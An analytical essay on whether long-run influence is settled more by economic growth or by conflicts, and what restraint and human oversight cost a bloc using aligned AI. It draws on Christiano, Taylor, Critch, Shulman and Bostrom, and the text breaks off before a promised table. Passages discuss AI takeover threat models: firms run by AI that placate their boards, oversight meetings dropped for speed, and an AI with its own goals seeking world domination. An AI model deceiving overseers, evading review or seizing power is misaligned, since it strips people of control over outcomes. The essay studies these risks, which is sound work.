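# How Much Long-Run Influence Is Decided by Conflict Rather Than Growth

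## What it means to gain or lose long-run influence

Long-run influence is how much an actor's preferences count in deciding what happens to land, energy and matter in the far future, on Earth and, if civilisation spreads that far, around other stars. States, firms and political movements already compete for sources of this influence, such as wealth, territory and military strength. Advanced AI matters because AI systems may come to do much of this competing for the people who direct them, and because the results may be hard to undo.

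Researchers disagree about how much long-run influence a careful competitor would end up with against an unrestrained one. Suppose two blocs of states each have half of the world's wealth, weapons and computing power, and each has aligned AI, meaning AI systems that reliably try to do what the bloc wants. One bloc uses every means that works, while the other refuses to blackmail foreign officials, tests each new system for months before relying on it, and keeps people in charge of decisions that machines could make faster.

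If a careful bloc and a less scrupulous rival each end up with about half of long-run influence, the careful bloc loses little by keeping its scruples and caution, and has no good reason to drop them. If it ends up with a tenth or nothing, its members face a harder choice, because keeping their scruples may leave the future in the control of people who have none. Which outcome occurs depends largely on whether the long-run division is settled mostly by ordinary economic growth or by a few wars, seizures of power and technology races.

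A *principal* is the person, group or state on whose behalf an AI system acts. A *restrained principal* gives up some effective means of competing because of scruples, caution or a wish to keep humans making the decisions. A *decisive conflict* is a war, seizure of power or technology race whose result greatly changes shares of long-run influence and is hard to reverse.

### Copying a rival's strategy

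The usual starting point is a thought experiment from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), in which AI with goals its makers never wanted (unaligned AI) controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that humans then get at least 99% of the universe, on average across the possible outcomes. This hope rests on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that a similarly sized group of humans can match any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, and so gain a similar amount of *flexible influence*. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for, as with money or secure control of land. Christiano specifies flexible influence because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run.

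"Stealing" a strategy here only means imitating it. If an unaligned AI grows rich by running data centres, an aligned AI can run data centres too and earn profits of its own. Some strategies, such as preferring to work with those who share one's values, depend on the size of the group using them, so a majority can copy them from a minority but not the reverse.

Christiano takes the underlying symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which states it mathematically. In a unit-sum game, each of n players picks an action. The actions and an unknown fact about the world determine each player's share, which is never negative, and the shares add up to one. The game is symmetric if swapping the players' positions only swaps their shares, so no player has a built-in advantage. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions jointly, possibly at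 random.

Taylor proves a copying theorem for such games. Suppose a coalition contains at least (k−1)/k of the players, for some whole number k greater than one. Then, given the policy of everyone else, it has a policy that yields at least (k−1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. The proof is short:

1. Treat all the opponents as one group.
2. Divide the coalition into k−1 teams, each as large as that group, and let any leftover players do anything.
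3. Have each team draw its actions independently from the same distribution that the opponents use.
4. By symmetry each team expects exactly what the opponents expect, so the opponents cannot expect more than 1/k.

With k = 100, this is Christiano's case. With k = 2, it covers the two equal blocs, and each can secure half the influence in expectation by copying the other.

For sizes in between, the guarantee is weaker. A coalition with 60% of the players is guaranteed only half the total, because it has more than 1/2 of the players but less than 2/3. A commenter under Taylor's post at first took the theorem to imply that a majority can never lose a symmetric zero-sum game (a game in which one side's gain is another's loss), then withdrew the claim and pointed to a counterexample. In a simple version, five players each choose red or blue. Everyone on the more popular colour pays one unit,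 and those on the less popular colour divide the money. Two players team up and choose one of each colour. If the other three all choose blue, four players pay, and the pair nets three units. If the three split two to one, the pair still nets half a unit, and the three can do no better than that. Two of the three can also choose one of each colour, but the third then always lands on the more popular colour and pays. If we convert the results to shares by adding one unit to each player's result and dividing by five, the three players, who make up 60% of the group, hold exactly 50% of the total. The commenter noted that in larger games of this kind, a coalition with nearly two-thirds of the players may get no more than half.

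Minorities can do far worse. In another of Taylor's games, the players who choose the most popular of k actions divide everything among themselves. If a majority agrees on a randomly chosen action, an outsider guesses it with probability 1/k, so the majority gets nearly everything when k is large. A bloc with 49% of the players can therefore end up with almost nothing, even though the rules treat all players alike and its rivals are no less scrupulous than it is. Symmetry protects equal blocs and large majorities, but it doesn't guarantee every bloc a share in proportion to its size.

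Taylor acknowledges the main difficulty in applying this to real competition. How an actor should gather resources depends on its situation, so the "actions" in the game have to represent ways of turning one's situation into a plan, and it is unclear how to infer these from a rival's behaviour. The coalition must also know the rival's policy. Secrecy is another worry, because a small group can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Taylor answers that the large coalition in her proof needs no more internal coordination than its opponent, since each of its teams acts alone.

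The argument fails for a different reason when a principal is restrained. The principal may know what its rival is doing and be fully able to do the same, but decline. The guarantee then no longer applies, because it covers only a coalition that actually plays the rival's policy. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, lists several ways in which good values could put their holders at this kind of disadvantage. They may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. The most competitive strategy may involve suffering or tyranny that they object to in itself. They may have frail biological humans to protect, and they may stop to think while a rival goes ahead. He concludes that the assumption may well be false in important ways.

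Christiano calls it a good enough approximation to act on, but he doesn't claim it is strictly true either, and he lists eleven ways it might fail. One is that an agent without scruples about how it acquires resources could pull ahead, though he expects the effect to be small. He and Carlsmith differ mainly over how much scruples handicap an agent. Taylor's theorems can't settle this because they don't include such a handicap.

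### Why a growing economy does not settle it

Production and trade are positive-sum, so every participant can gain in absolute terms. But a slow grower can become far richer than it was and still lose much of its influence, because shares of influence always add up to one, and any increase in one participant's share leaves less for the others.

Suppose the two blocs start equally rich, and for a century the unrestrained bloc grows at 3% a year and the careful bloc at 2%, compounding continuously. Although the careful bloc becomes about 7.4 times as rich, its rival becomes about 20 times as rich, so the careful bloc's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 27%.

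Being 7.4 times as rich may be what counts over a century, but that is much less plausible over the very long run. Christiano argues in his post that the long-term outcome depends on how much influence different preferences have and on which outcomes are achievable. The achievable outcomes depend mostly on distant stars, which nobody can yet affect. A civilisation that expands sooner reaches more of them, but present decisions shift the start of expansion by decades, while astronomical change takes "millions of millennia". He infers that our decisions matter for the long term mostly by changing the relative weights of different preferences, or by causing extinction.

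If he is right, the extra output of the coming century adds almost nothing to the final total, and matters mainly because it affects what fraction of that total its owner can claim. An optimist about restraint therefore needs more than the fact that growth is positive-sum. It would also have to be true, for instance, that restraint barely lowers growth, or that growth ends before the gap becomes large.

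Scholars of international relations have long argued over absolute and relative gains. A state that looks to absolute gains asks whether it is better off than before, while one that looks to relative gains asks whether it gains more than the other party (Open University, *China and the USA*). Realists hold that fear of a partner's larger gain often blocks cooperation. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal (1991) found that this effect is serious between two actors but much weaker with more than two. The arithmetic of shares supports this, because one of two blocs can gain share only if the other loses it, whereas two of three blocs can both gain at the third's expense and so have something to bargain over. In a later exchange (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and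 Snidal replied with a further proof.

Much of that literature concerns how far states *care* about relative position. The Open University adds that even many realists expect them to care most when they face a powerful and hostile rival. According to an essay in E-IR, an international-relations website, cooperation for absolute gains becomes feasible where the losses from fighting are large enough to prevent conflict. That may well describe how governments behave. But when the thing being divided is more or less fixed in size, one bloc's gain comes out of others' shares, so a bloc that feels safe, trades happily and never thinks about its rank can still lose share.

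A territorial dispute has the same structure on a small scale. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) discusses the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the border status quo that China had largely imposed in 1962. Both countries could benefit from the goodwill that followed, but India still got less of the disputed land than it wanted, and China kept what it had.

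### Keeping the accounts

Shares are awkward to track over time, because a push that moves a 50% share a long way hardly moves a 99% share at all. Odds are easier to work with. For a share s, the odds are s/(1−s). If influence follows wealth, the odds between two blocs are simply the ratio of their wealth, and a steady difference in growth rates changes the natural logarithm of the odds by the same amount every year. Conflicts add sudden jumps. That gives a simple account:

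final log-odds = initial log-odds + sum of growth gaps + sum of jumps from conflicts

A growth gap is the actor's growth rate in a given year minus the combined growth rate of everyone else. A jump is the change in log-odds caused by a war, a seizure of power or a technology race. The equation puts a slow decline and a lost war on the same scale, but it is an accounting identity and can't predict anything by itself. The table shows how far a bloc that starts with half has to move, and how long that would take with a growth gap of one percentage point a year.

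| Share | Odds | Log-odds | Years at a one-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 27% | 1 to 2.7 | −1.0 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 | 220 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.9 | 690 |

A war that cuts a bloc from half of the world to a tenth is a jump of −2.2 in log-odds. A growth gap of one percentage point would take 220 years to have the same effect, and a gap of a tenth of a point would take 2,200 years. Whether war or growth decides more therefore depends on how large the jumps are, how often they come, in which direction they go, and how long unequal growth continues. The fact that economies grow every year while great wars are rare doesn't settle the question, and neither does the violence of war.

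Restraint can worsen both sums. It can slow an actor's growth, and the *growth penalty* is the fraction by which it lowers the actor's growth rate relative to its rivals'. If rivals grow at 3% a year and the penalty is a tenth, the gap is 0.3 percentage points a year. Restraint may also lower the actor's chance of winning a given conflict or make a defeat more damaging. It may change the number of conflicts too, perhaps for the better if a careful bloc starts fewer of them.

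The size of the conflict term is separate from how much influence a bloc loses through restraint, though people often confuse the two. Wars might decide nearly everything, and a restrained bloc would still lose nothing in expectation if it fought as well as its rivals. A restrained bloc with a persistent growth penalty could gradually lose its influence even if there were no wars.

Some changes in share come from neither faster growth nor conflict. Christiano imagines that the unaligned AI with 1% of resources spends all of them on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs because they also care about the present. The AI could then end up with around 10% of the influence. In the accounts, its odds rise from 1:99 to about 1:10, a shift of 2.3, slightly larger than that from the lost war above. Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage. In a comment on the post,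 Wei Dai called that view "too glib". He was not sure the advantage would come only once, and he thought even a single loss of this kind could forfeit much of the universe's potential value. The advantage would recur if humans consumed most of their income every year while the AI reinvested all of its own, because the AI's resources would then keep growing faster.

Averaging log-odds over the possible outcomes gives a useless answer when an actor could be eliminated. An actor that loses everything has odds of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In these cases, one has to calculate the actor's share in each outcome and average the shares instead.

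### Expected share, the risk of nothing, and the total

An expected share of influence does not show how much the outcome could vary, which people reasonably care about. Taylor's copying theorem and Christiano's hope for 99% both concern expected shares. An expected half could come from a treaty that gives each bloc half or from a coin toss for everything. Christiano is relaxed about such gambles. When humans with different aims cannot coordinate as tightly as a unified group of AIs, one remedy he suggests is a lottery among the humans to concentrate their influence. A fair lottery leaves each entrant's expected share unchanged, but almost all entrants end up with nothing.

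Competition can also reduce the total left to share. Carlsmith distinguishes this problem, negative-sum competition, from failures of strategy-stealing. In negative-sum competition, everyone ends up worse off than under some available alternative, as when rivals racing to settle space burn up much of what they are racing for. Failures of strategy-stealing put good values at a disadvantage even when nothing is wasted. He is hopeful about the waste because all parties would like to prevent it and can try to coordinate. A competitive disadvantage is harder to bargain away, since the side that benefits may not want to remove it.

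Four hypothetical futures for the careful bloc show how the considerations can diverge. The war in the third row does no damage, while the war in the last row has a 10% chance of killing everyone.

| Future | Chance of ending with nothing | Average part of the undamaged total | Value to a bloc with square-root preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, equal split | 0% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Peaceful decline to a secure 27% | 0% | 27% | 0.52 |
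| Even war for everything | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Even war that may kill everyone | 55% | 45% | 0.45 |

How the careful bloc should rank these depends on how value rises with resources. For some aims, value rises in proportion to resources. Someone who wants as many flourishing lives as possible, for example, may count twice as many galaxies as twice as good. With such *linear* preferences only the average matters, and even the war that may kill everyone beats the peaceful decline, by 45 to 27. For most ordinary aims, value rises more slowly as resources increase. The last column uses a simple form of this *diminishing* value, the square root of the share obtained. The peaceful decline then beats both wars, though it beats the harmless one only narrowly.

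People with modest aims have good reason to fear elimination much more than decline. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so even a tiny fraction of the resources around other stars would support long, comfortable lives for everyone now alive and a great many descendants. Suppose a bloc could do everything it wants with 1% of the total. The peaceful decline to 27% would satisfy it fully, while war would give it at best an even chance of satisfaction. It therefore has good reason to accept a growth penalty that someone with linear aims would find unacceptable.

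Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that people sometimes use "the strategy-stealing assumption" to mean that humans can capture similar influence, and sometimes to mean the stronger claim that capturing it would lead to an acceptable outcome. The stronger claim depends on what humans value and on how the universe is arranged. Someone with modest aims might get an acceptable outcome even if the assumption fails badly, while someone whose aims scale linearly with resources might keep a full proportional share and still regard the rest as a vast loss.

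Someone can be content with a small share of the world's resources only if that share is secure and they are willing to leave the rest alone. A holder with 1% may find it hard to defend against a holder with 99%, though Christiano points out that a minority able to threaten everyone with destruction might extract more than its size suggests. Christiano also mentions "meddling preferences", where one party cares about what another does with its own part of the universe. Someone who wants a good life for their family and community can accept strangers running the other 99%, but someone who wants there to be no torture anywhere cannot, unless the strangers want the same or will agree to it as part of a bargain.

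## The case that growth decides most of it and restraint costs little

People who think restraint sacrifices little influence usually accept that an actor loses share if it grows more slowly than its rivals. They expect the loss to be small because an actor can keep its values and still do almost everything its rivals do to grow rich. On this view, economic competition poses little threat to a careful bloc. The remaining danger comes from war and theft, which nearly everyone has reasons to prevent.

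### An argument about automated companies

Christiano made much of this case in the discussion under Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Critch, an AI researcher, describes companies that hand their management to AI systems. The most automated firms work fastest and trade mainly with one another, until together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely placate them. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need, and humanity dies out. Critch blames competitive pressure, because every board wishes all the boards would slow down but none manages to arrange it.

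Christiano asked why these companies would stop benefiting their shareholders if their AI systems were aligned. An aligned firm could automate just as fully, make the same trades and produce just as efficiently, then hand the proceeds to its owners. Competition may force firms to produce and save a great deal, but it doesn't determine what the owners do with the money. He then addressed the worry that anyone who saves less than the maximum gets outcompeted. He answered that the efficiency loss needed to preserve human values "seems very small even over cosmological time", and linked to an essay by Carl Shulman. He thought competition would do harm most obviously through a space race with insecure property rights, or through war between blocs that save more and blocs that save less, so he wanted people to discuss treaties that could prevent such wars.

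Critch agreed that supporting humans is a small burden in the long run. But he thought that ignoring human values could bring more than a tiny advantage early on, while several groups are racing to deploy powerful AI. He did not see war and races as a separate subject, because harm from competition was what he had been warning about. He thought humanity would survive only by striking bargains, and that it was on course to fail at this without new work on cooperation and governance. He saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom on AI safety this century and drive humanity extinct.

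Christiano estimated in reply that if the average saver puts away 99% of income and one actor only 95%, that actor's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. In the simplest model, where wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the share falls by a little under a third. The actor's wealth grows about 4% more slowly than everyone else's, so it increases about 6,900-fold while theirs increases 10,000-fold. Christiano added that taxes typically move far more than this from high savers to low savers.

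Low-tax countries might gradually win out, but he judged that this would happen even more slowly and was "dwarfed by the typical rate of expropriation from war". That remark fits badly with the idea that growth decides most long-run influence. Christiano claims that preserving human values slows growth very little. Someone can accept this and still believe that wars will shift shares of influence much more than growth does. To conclude that a bloc that preserves human values will keep its share, an optimist also has to expect that the blocs will mostly avoid fighting, or that the careful bloc will fight as well as its rival.

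Critch tried to explain where an early advantage could come from with an example of two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture within A comes to care only about efficiency. The subculture makes A more productive, A starts to threaten B, and B lets a similar subculture develop to keep up. Each step is too small to alarm regulators. Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake would outgrow people who want human flourishing but who invest just as hard to have influence later. Critch answered that anyone seeking influence would find it easiest to copy the power-seekers or invest in them. Christiano accepted that this could happen once the power-seekers were ahead, but asked again what had put them ahead.

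Critch never quite answers that in general terms, but his story contains a plausible answer. In it, company boards at first meet regularly with the AI systems that run their companies, to keep the systems' decisions in line with what the boards want. They stop because the meetings slow the companies down. If human oversight always slows a company down, it may be a much larger disadvantage than having human values.

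### Shulman's two civilisations

The essay Christiano linked to, Shulman's *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), concerns two advanced civilisations that start to colonise an otherwise empty universe from neighbouring positions at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman asks how much of the universe the Locusts would take, and concludes that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive.

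His main reason is that the Eudaimonians can postpone pursuing what they care about. They too can expand at close to maximum speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then turn resources into happy lives. Until then, the two fleets differ only in their instructions. Both send out probes that land, build more probes and send those onwards. Every probe needs an AI system, astronomical records and a vast store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes). Orders to create welfare at the end might add one part in a billion to that store. They could simply tell the probes to obey later instructions, which would let the Eudaimonians work out their values on the way.

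Propulsion, factories and shielding would weigh far more than the data, so Shulman supposes that the additional instructions slow travel by about one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts. Chance events such as meteorite strikes or an awkward gap between stars would matter more. These figures are illustrative guesses about machines nobody has built, but even if the storage estimate were a hundred times too low, the lag would be only one light year.

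The argument also requires the race to end. If unclaimed resources were unlimited, faster probes would eventually surround slower ones and cut them off, however small the speed difference. In the actual universe, expansion carries distant galaxies away, so only those within a few billion light years or so are potentially reachable. The instructions must also survive copying. Shulman expects them to, because computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors, which animals cannot do when they reproduce.

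Whether the Eudaimonians can keep a lead over the Locusts depends on the size of their speed penalty. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light years apart, as in one of Shulman's examples. In the direction away from the Locusts, the Eudaimonians begin with a lead of 10 light years. Over 10 billion light years, a penalty of one part in a trillion reduces that lead by only 0.01 light years. A penalty of one part in a billion eliminates it, because the journey is a billion times longer than the lead. If the Eudaimonians travelled 1% more slowly, the Locusts would overtake them after about 1,000 light years, roughly a hundredth of the way across the Milky Way.

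Carlsmith worries about a penalty of about that size. His locusts might burn up an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which makes no sense for anyone who wants to use the galaxy. Shulman had anticipated this, and argued that if wasteful burning noticeably increased speed, the Eudaimonians would at first burn resources too, because they would end up with more to use. They would cut back as unclaimed space ran out, and would have no reason to burn the last systems they reached. So they could keep pace with the locusts, but would waste some resources, and Shulman doesn't try to estimate how much.

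The economist Robin Hanson commented that this plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Another commenter asked whether settlers could hold the systems they had claimed without using all their resources on defence. Shulman thought the distances between stars would help and that, at worst, settlers could quickly use up their resources on computation. He conceded that the need for defence could interfere with very long plans, such as extracting a system's energy slowly over trillions of years.

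Even if all of this is right, Shulman's Eudaimonians compete in almost the same way as the Locusts, though they ultimately want different things. They never pause to review their plans, never refuse a profitable method, and never use resources for themselves along the way. His argument makes it plausible that *having* good values is only a small disadvantage. But a restrained principal holds back while the competition is still going on, and Shulman's figure of one part in a trillion doesn't measure how much it loses by doing so.

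### Caring about the present

Christiano comes closer to discussing restraint in his 2019 post on the strategy-stealing assumption, where he considers what humans want besides influence over the far future. He simplifies the problem by looking only at the part of each actor's preferences that concerns the long term. People who care less about the long term start with less weight among these preferences, but the resources they do devote to the future can then grow like anyone else's. He therefore treats the advantage of a more far-sighted AI as a one-time gain.

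A commenter on that post saw a deeper conflict between long-run success and AI systems that respect what their users want in the short term. Christiano replied that he meant wishes such as making money and staying in control of it, or acquiring flexible influence for later use, rather than detailed orders such as "start a car company". An AI system that follows such wishes can decide for itself which business to start and build whatever defences its owner needs. On this account, most short-term preferences are compatible with defending oneself and gathering resources.

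He makes an exception for preferences about *how* one gathers resources. If such scruples are strong, strategy-stealing probably fails unless the majority can agree to stop anyone who lacks them. In his original example humans hold 99% of resources, so they could plausibly enforce their rules. When two blocs are equal, neither has that majority. A careful bloc that tried to stop its rival from cheating would start a conflict with an opponent of its own size, and its scruples would put it at little disadvantage only if it could win or deter that conflict.

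Shulman was more hopeful about enforcement in the discussion under Critch's post. He argued that the leading powers are few enough to bargain with one another and strong enough to bear a large "tax" for safety while staying ahead of smaller actors. He put annual output at over $20 trillion for the United States, over $40 trillion for the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together, and over $14 trillion for China, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. He allowed that this could change if AI let small firms and countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them. The leading powers' advantage over smaller actors also doesn't protect them from one another.

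### What a small handicap does over a long expansion

Whether restraint costs something once or every year makes an enormous difference. Suppose the careful bloc and its rival start with equal wealth and influence follows wealth. If restraint costs the careful bloc a fraction c of its wealth once, and both then grow at the same rate, its final share is

share = (1 − c) / (2 − c)

A one-off loss of 10% gives 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. However long the blocs go on growing, that number stays the same.

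Now suppose that restraint lowers the growth rate instead. Let G be the factor by which the rival grows and p the growth penalty. The careful bloc grows by the factor G^(1−p), so its final share is

share = G^(1−p) / (G + G^(1−p)) = 1 / (1 + G^p)

When the rival's wealth grows a billionfold, it multiplies by e (about 2.72) 20.7 times over, so G^p equals e^(20.7p). A 1% penalty makes G^p 1.23 and leaves the careful bloc with about 45%, while a 10% penalty makes it 7.9 and leaves the bloc with about 11%.

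| Cost of restraint | Share if the rival grows 1,000-fold | Share if the rival grows a billionfold | Share if the rival grows a billion billionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of wealth, once | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Growth penalty of 0.1% | 49.8% | 49.5% | 49% |
| Growth penalty of 1% | 48% | 45% | 40% |
| Growth penalty of 5% | 41% | 26% | 11% |
| Growth penalty of 10% | 33% | 11% | 1.6% |
| Growth penalty of 25% | 15% | 0.6% | 0.003% |

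The speed of growth doesn't appear in the formula, so the careful bloc ends up with the same share whether a billionfold expansion takes about 690 years, at 3% a year, or about 69 years, at 30%. AI that speeds up both economies equally would bring the loss forward without changing its size. A billionfold expansion isn't an extravagant assumption for the long run, since the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity now uses.

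As a rule of thumb, a growth penalty matters little when the penalty multiplied by the number of e-foldings is much less than one. Critch made a related point about alignment, warning against treating a number very close to 1 as if it were 1. For example, 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is almost zero. Shulman would not dispute the arithmetic, since his case relies on the reachable universe running out before a tiny handicap can build up. The claim that restraint sacrifices little therefore applies to losses that happen once, or that recur but are very small compared with the growth still to come. The formula assumes that a bloc's growth rate doesn't depend on its size, so it would understate the loss if bigger economies grew faster.

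### Which kinds of restraint keep costing

Consumption can act like a one-off loss or like a lower growth rate. Suppose that assets earn 10% a year, the rival reinvests everything, and the careful bloc spends 1% of its starting wealth on its people every year. It could have paid for all of that spending by setting aside a tenth of its wealth at the beginning, so it ends up with 47% of the combined wealth, the same as after a one-off loss of 10%. If it instead spends 1% of its *current* wealth every year, it spends the same amount in the first year, but it grows at 9% while its rival grows at 10%, and after a billionfold expansion it has 11%.

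The cost would still be one-time if people's allowance grew instead of staying fixed. If it started at the same level and rose by 5% a year, the bloc would need to set aside a fifth of its wealth, and its share would end up at about 44%. By then its people would be consuming some 30,000 times as much as at the start. This supports Christiano's claim that a society could give everyone a rapidly rising quality of life out of a small part of its initial wealth. But people would have to let their consumption fall ever further behind their income, which they have not done so far. Christiano put the global savings rate at only about 25%. If the careful bloc kept saving a quarter of its income while its rival saved nearly all, and growth were proportional to saving, the careful bloc's share would drop from half to a tenth of one per cent by the time the rival had grown 10,000-fold.

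How much a careful bloc loses through human review depends on whether the delays add up. If it adopts its rival's inventions after testing each for six months, it stays six months behind. With both economies growing at 10% a year, that makes it about 5% poorer than its rival and leaves it with 49% of their combined wealth. The bloc loses much more if it needs each generation of technology to build the next and can't start building until it has reviewed the last one. Suppose a generation takes five years to develop and six months to review. The bloc then grows about 9% more slowly than a rival that skips the review, and its share falls to 13% by the time the rival has grown a billionfold. If AI shortens development to six months but review still takes six months, the bloc grows half as fast as its rival and ends up with about 0.003%.

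So a human committee that slows growth only a little today could become the restraint that slows it most as machines do more of the research. Christiano would answer that a well-aligned AI system doesn't need constant checking. In his view, a system that does good things only when someone can check has failed at alignment and should be fixed. Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it and the things those values protect. When parents hire a guard for their children, they supply the values and the guard supplies the labour. Humans could likewise leave the labour to AI systems and still decide what it is for.

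That would greatly reduce the time human control takes, though it also narrows what humans control. A bloc can save time this way if it only wants people to decide what to do with the proceeds, but not if it insists that people approve each military or commercial decision. Its members must then be able to trust the systems without watching them, and cutting back on review is risky until someone can establish that the systems are trustworthy.

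Ethical limits vary even more in how much they slow growth. A bloc that passes up one chance to defraud a trading partner loses that deal, but its growth rate doesn't change. If it always pays more than its rival for safe working conditions, it earns a lower return every year. A ban on one industry may reduce growth only slightly when capital can earn nearly as much elsewhere. The loss would be far greater if the cheapest labour were AI systems working under conditions that the bloc regarded as cruel, because refusing to use it would affect almost everything the bloc produced. Scruples can also increase growth, for instance when other parties prefer to deal with someone who keeps promises. Enforcement helps most where the loss would otherwise recur. For example, a fraud law that binds both blocs removes the disadvantage that a bloc would face every year if it alone refrained from fraud.

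### Whether the richer bloc would leave the poorer one alone

All these shares depend on the careful bloc keeping what it owns. Optimists argue that even very powerful actors gain from secure property, because seizing wealth by force is risky and weakens the rules that protect their own wealth. Most societies could easily overpower their citizens over 80, yet they don't confiscate those citizens' savings, because everyone else would then fear that their own savings were next. Optimists who apply this reasoning to AI expect that even AI systems with their own goals could grow far richer than humans by lawful means, and would have little reason to rob humans who posed no threat to them. Such systems may also become obsolete in time, and would then want the same protection from their successors.

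A careful bloc that grows slowly becomes a less tempting target as its share of total wealth shrinks. Suppose a growth penalty of 10% has reduced that share to 11%. A rival that seized everything would increase its own holdings by only about an eighth, whereas it would have doubled them if the two had held equal amounts. If the war destroyed more than 11% of the total, the rival would end up poorer even if it were sure to win. But the careful bloc also becomes easier to defeat. Which effect matters more depends on how strongly an advantage in resources raises the chance of winning, which contest models address.

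The objection is that powerful actors need to respect one another's property only while they need one another. Once the weaker side has nothing to trade and no means of resisting, the stronger side can take its property while still protecting that of its own members. European empires protected property at home while they seized land overseas. Pensioners are a poor comparison for the weaker side, because they have votes and families, and most younger people expect to grow old. A bloc that is pulling ahead has no similar reason to expect to become weak later.

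One reply is that the faster bloc may not stay united. If it contains many firms, states and AI systems that fear one another, each benefits from general rules and may worry that robbing an outsider would set a precedent for robbing it later. The argument is therefore much stronger for a world of many owners whose fortunes rise and fall than for a world of two united blocs, one steadily outgrowing the other. In a two-bloc world, the careful side would do well to negotiate borders and means of enforcement while it still has about half of everything, and the agreement would have to hold even after its rival no longer needed it.

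## The case that a few conflicts decide it

People who think conflict decides most long-run influence expect that, given enough time, an agreement between unequal blocs will break down. They point to how much growth a single defeat can undo. Suppose the careful bloc grows one percentage point a year faster than the other and, over a century, climbs from half of their combined wealth to 73%. It then loses a war that leaves it with a tenth. The log-odds of its share fall from +1.0 to −2.2, and with the same one-point advantage it would need about 320 years to return to 73%.

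Total defeat is worse than slow growth because it leaves a bloc with nothing to invest, so no growth rate can help it. A bloc that has only fallen behind still has land, machines and people, and it can recover if it finds better policies or its rival stumbles.

Even rare decisive conflicts can matter over such long periods. During a billionfold expansion at 3% a year, a yearly risk of 0.1% gives an even chance of at least one decisive conflict, and a yearly risk of 1% makes one almost certain. Faster growth weakens this argument somewhat because it shortens the expansion. At 30% a year, even a yearly risk of 1% gives only an even chance of a decisive conflict. But the risk may come from new weapons rather than the passage of time, in which case faster technological progress would bring the dangerous moments closer together without reducing their number.

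### A lead large enough to end the competition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its most extreme form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at almost every kind of thinking, would have such a lead. He thought this depended largely on the length of the "takeoff", the rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence. The leading project may finish before any other starts if the takeoff lasts days or weeks, but several projects will probably go through it at the same time if it lasts decades.

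The faster capability grows, the larger the advantage a given lead provides. If capability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader only 19% more capable than its nearest rival. If it doubles every week, the same lead makes the leader about 8,000 times as capable.

Bostrom thought the winner could form a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. The winner might not have to fight if it could disable its rivals' weapons or shut down their AI projects. The singleton would decide what everyone else could keep, and rivals' earlier economic success would no longer protect them.

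Bostrom also asked whether the holder of such a lead would use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to take over the world. That monopoly may have fallen short of a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom also thought human governments have reasons to hold back that an AI system with its own goals might lack. Governments dislike large risks, follow rules of conduct that don't maximise anything, and have trouble staying united behind a drastic plan.

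If a few conflicts decide long-run influence, a bloc that restrains itself is at a disadvantage. Suppose two blocs are equally likely to get a decisive lead in AI. If the rival gets it, the rival takes everything. If the restrained bloc gets it, it refuses to rule the world and uses its lead only to secure a permanent equal split. The restrained bloc's expected share is therefore half of 50%, or 25%, even though it is just as good at building AI. It could expect 50% if both blocs had bound themselves beforehand to share.

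Besides a fast takeoff, Bostrom's argument requires that rivals be unable to copy the leader's methods, steal its system or attack it before it is ready. It also requires capability inside a data centre to turn quickly into power over factories, armies and territory. If any of these conditions fails, the leader has a better chance of winning a conflict but no guarantee, so the size of that chance matters.

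### From an advantage to a chance of winning

Economists calculate such chances with contest functions. The best-known one comes from Gordon Tullock, who in 1980 was studying how people spend money to win favours from governments. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same kind of formula could describe battles, strikes, lawsuits and election campaigns. If the careful bloc puts in effort x and its rival puts in effort y, then

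careful bloc's chance of winning = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Effort here means whatever the sides commit to the contest, such as money or troops. The exponent m controls how strongly an advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. Hirshleifer called it the "mass effect parameter", but *decisiveness*, a name that Hausken (2016) reports from this literature, describes it better. As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference. Even a slight advantage in effort guarantees a win as m approaches infinity.

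Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, describe a derivation of the formula that makes m easier to understand. Each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random amount of luck, and the side that performs better wins. For a particular distribution of luck, this gives exactly the formula above. A low m means luck often outweighs effort.

Suppose restraint leaves the careful bloc with 10% less effort than its rival. The last column of the table gives the growth penalty that would lower the bloc's expected share as much as this shortfall does, over a billionfold expansion.

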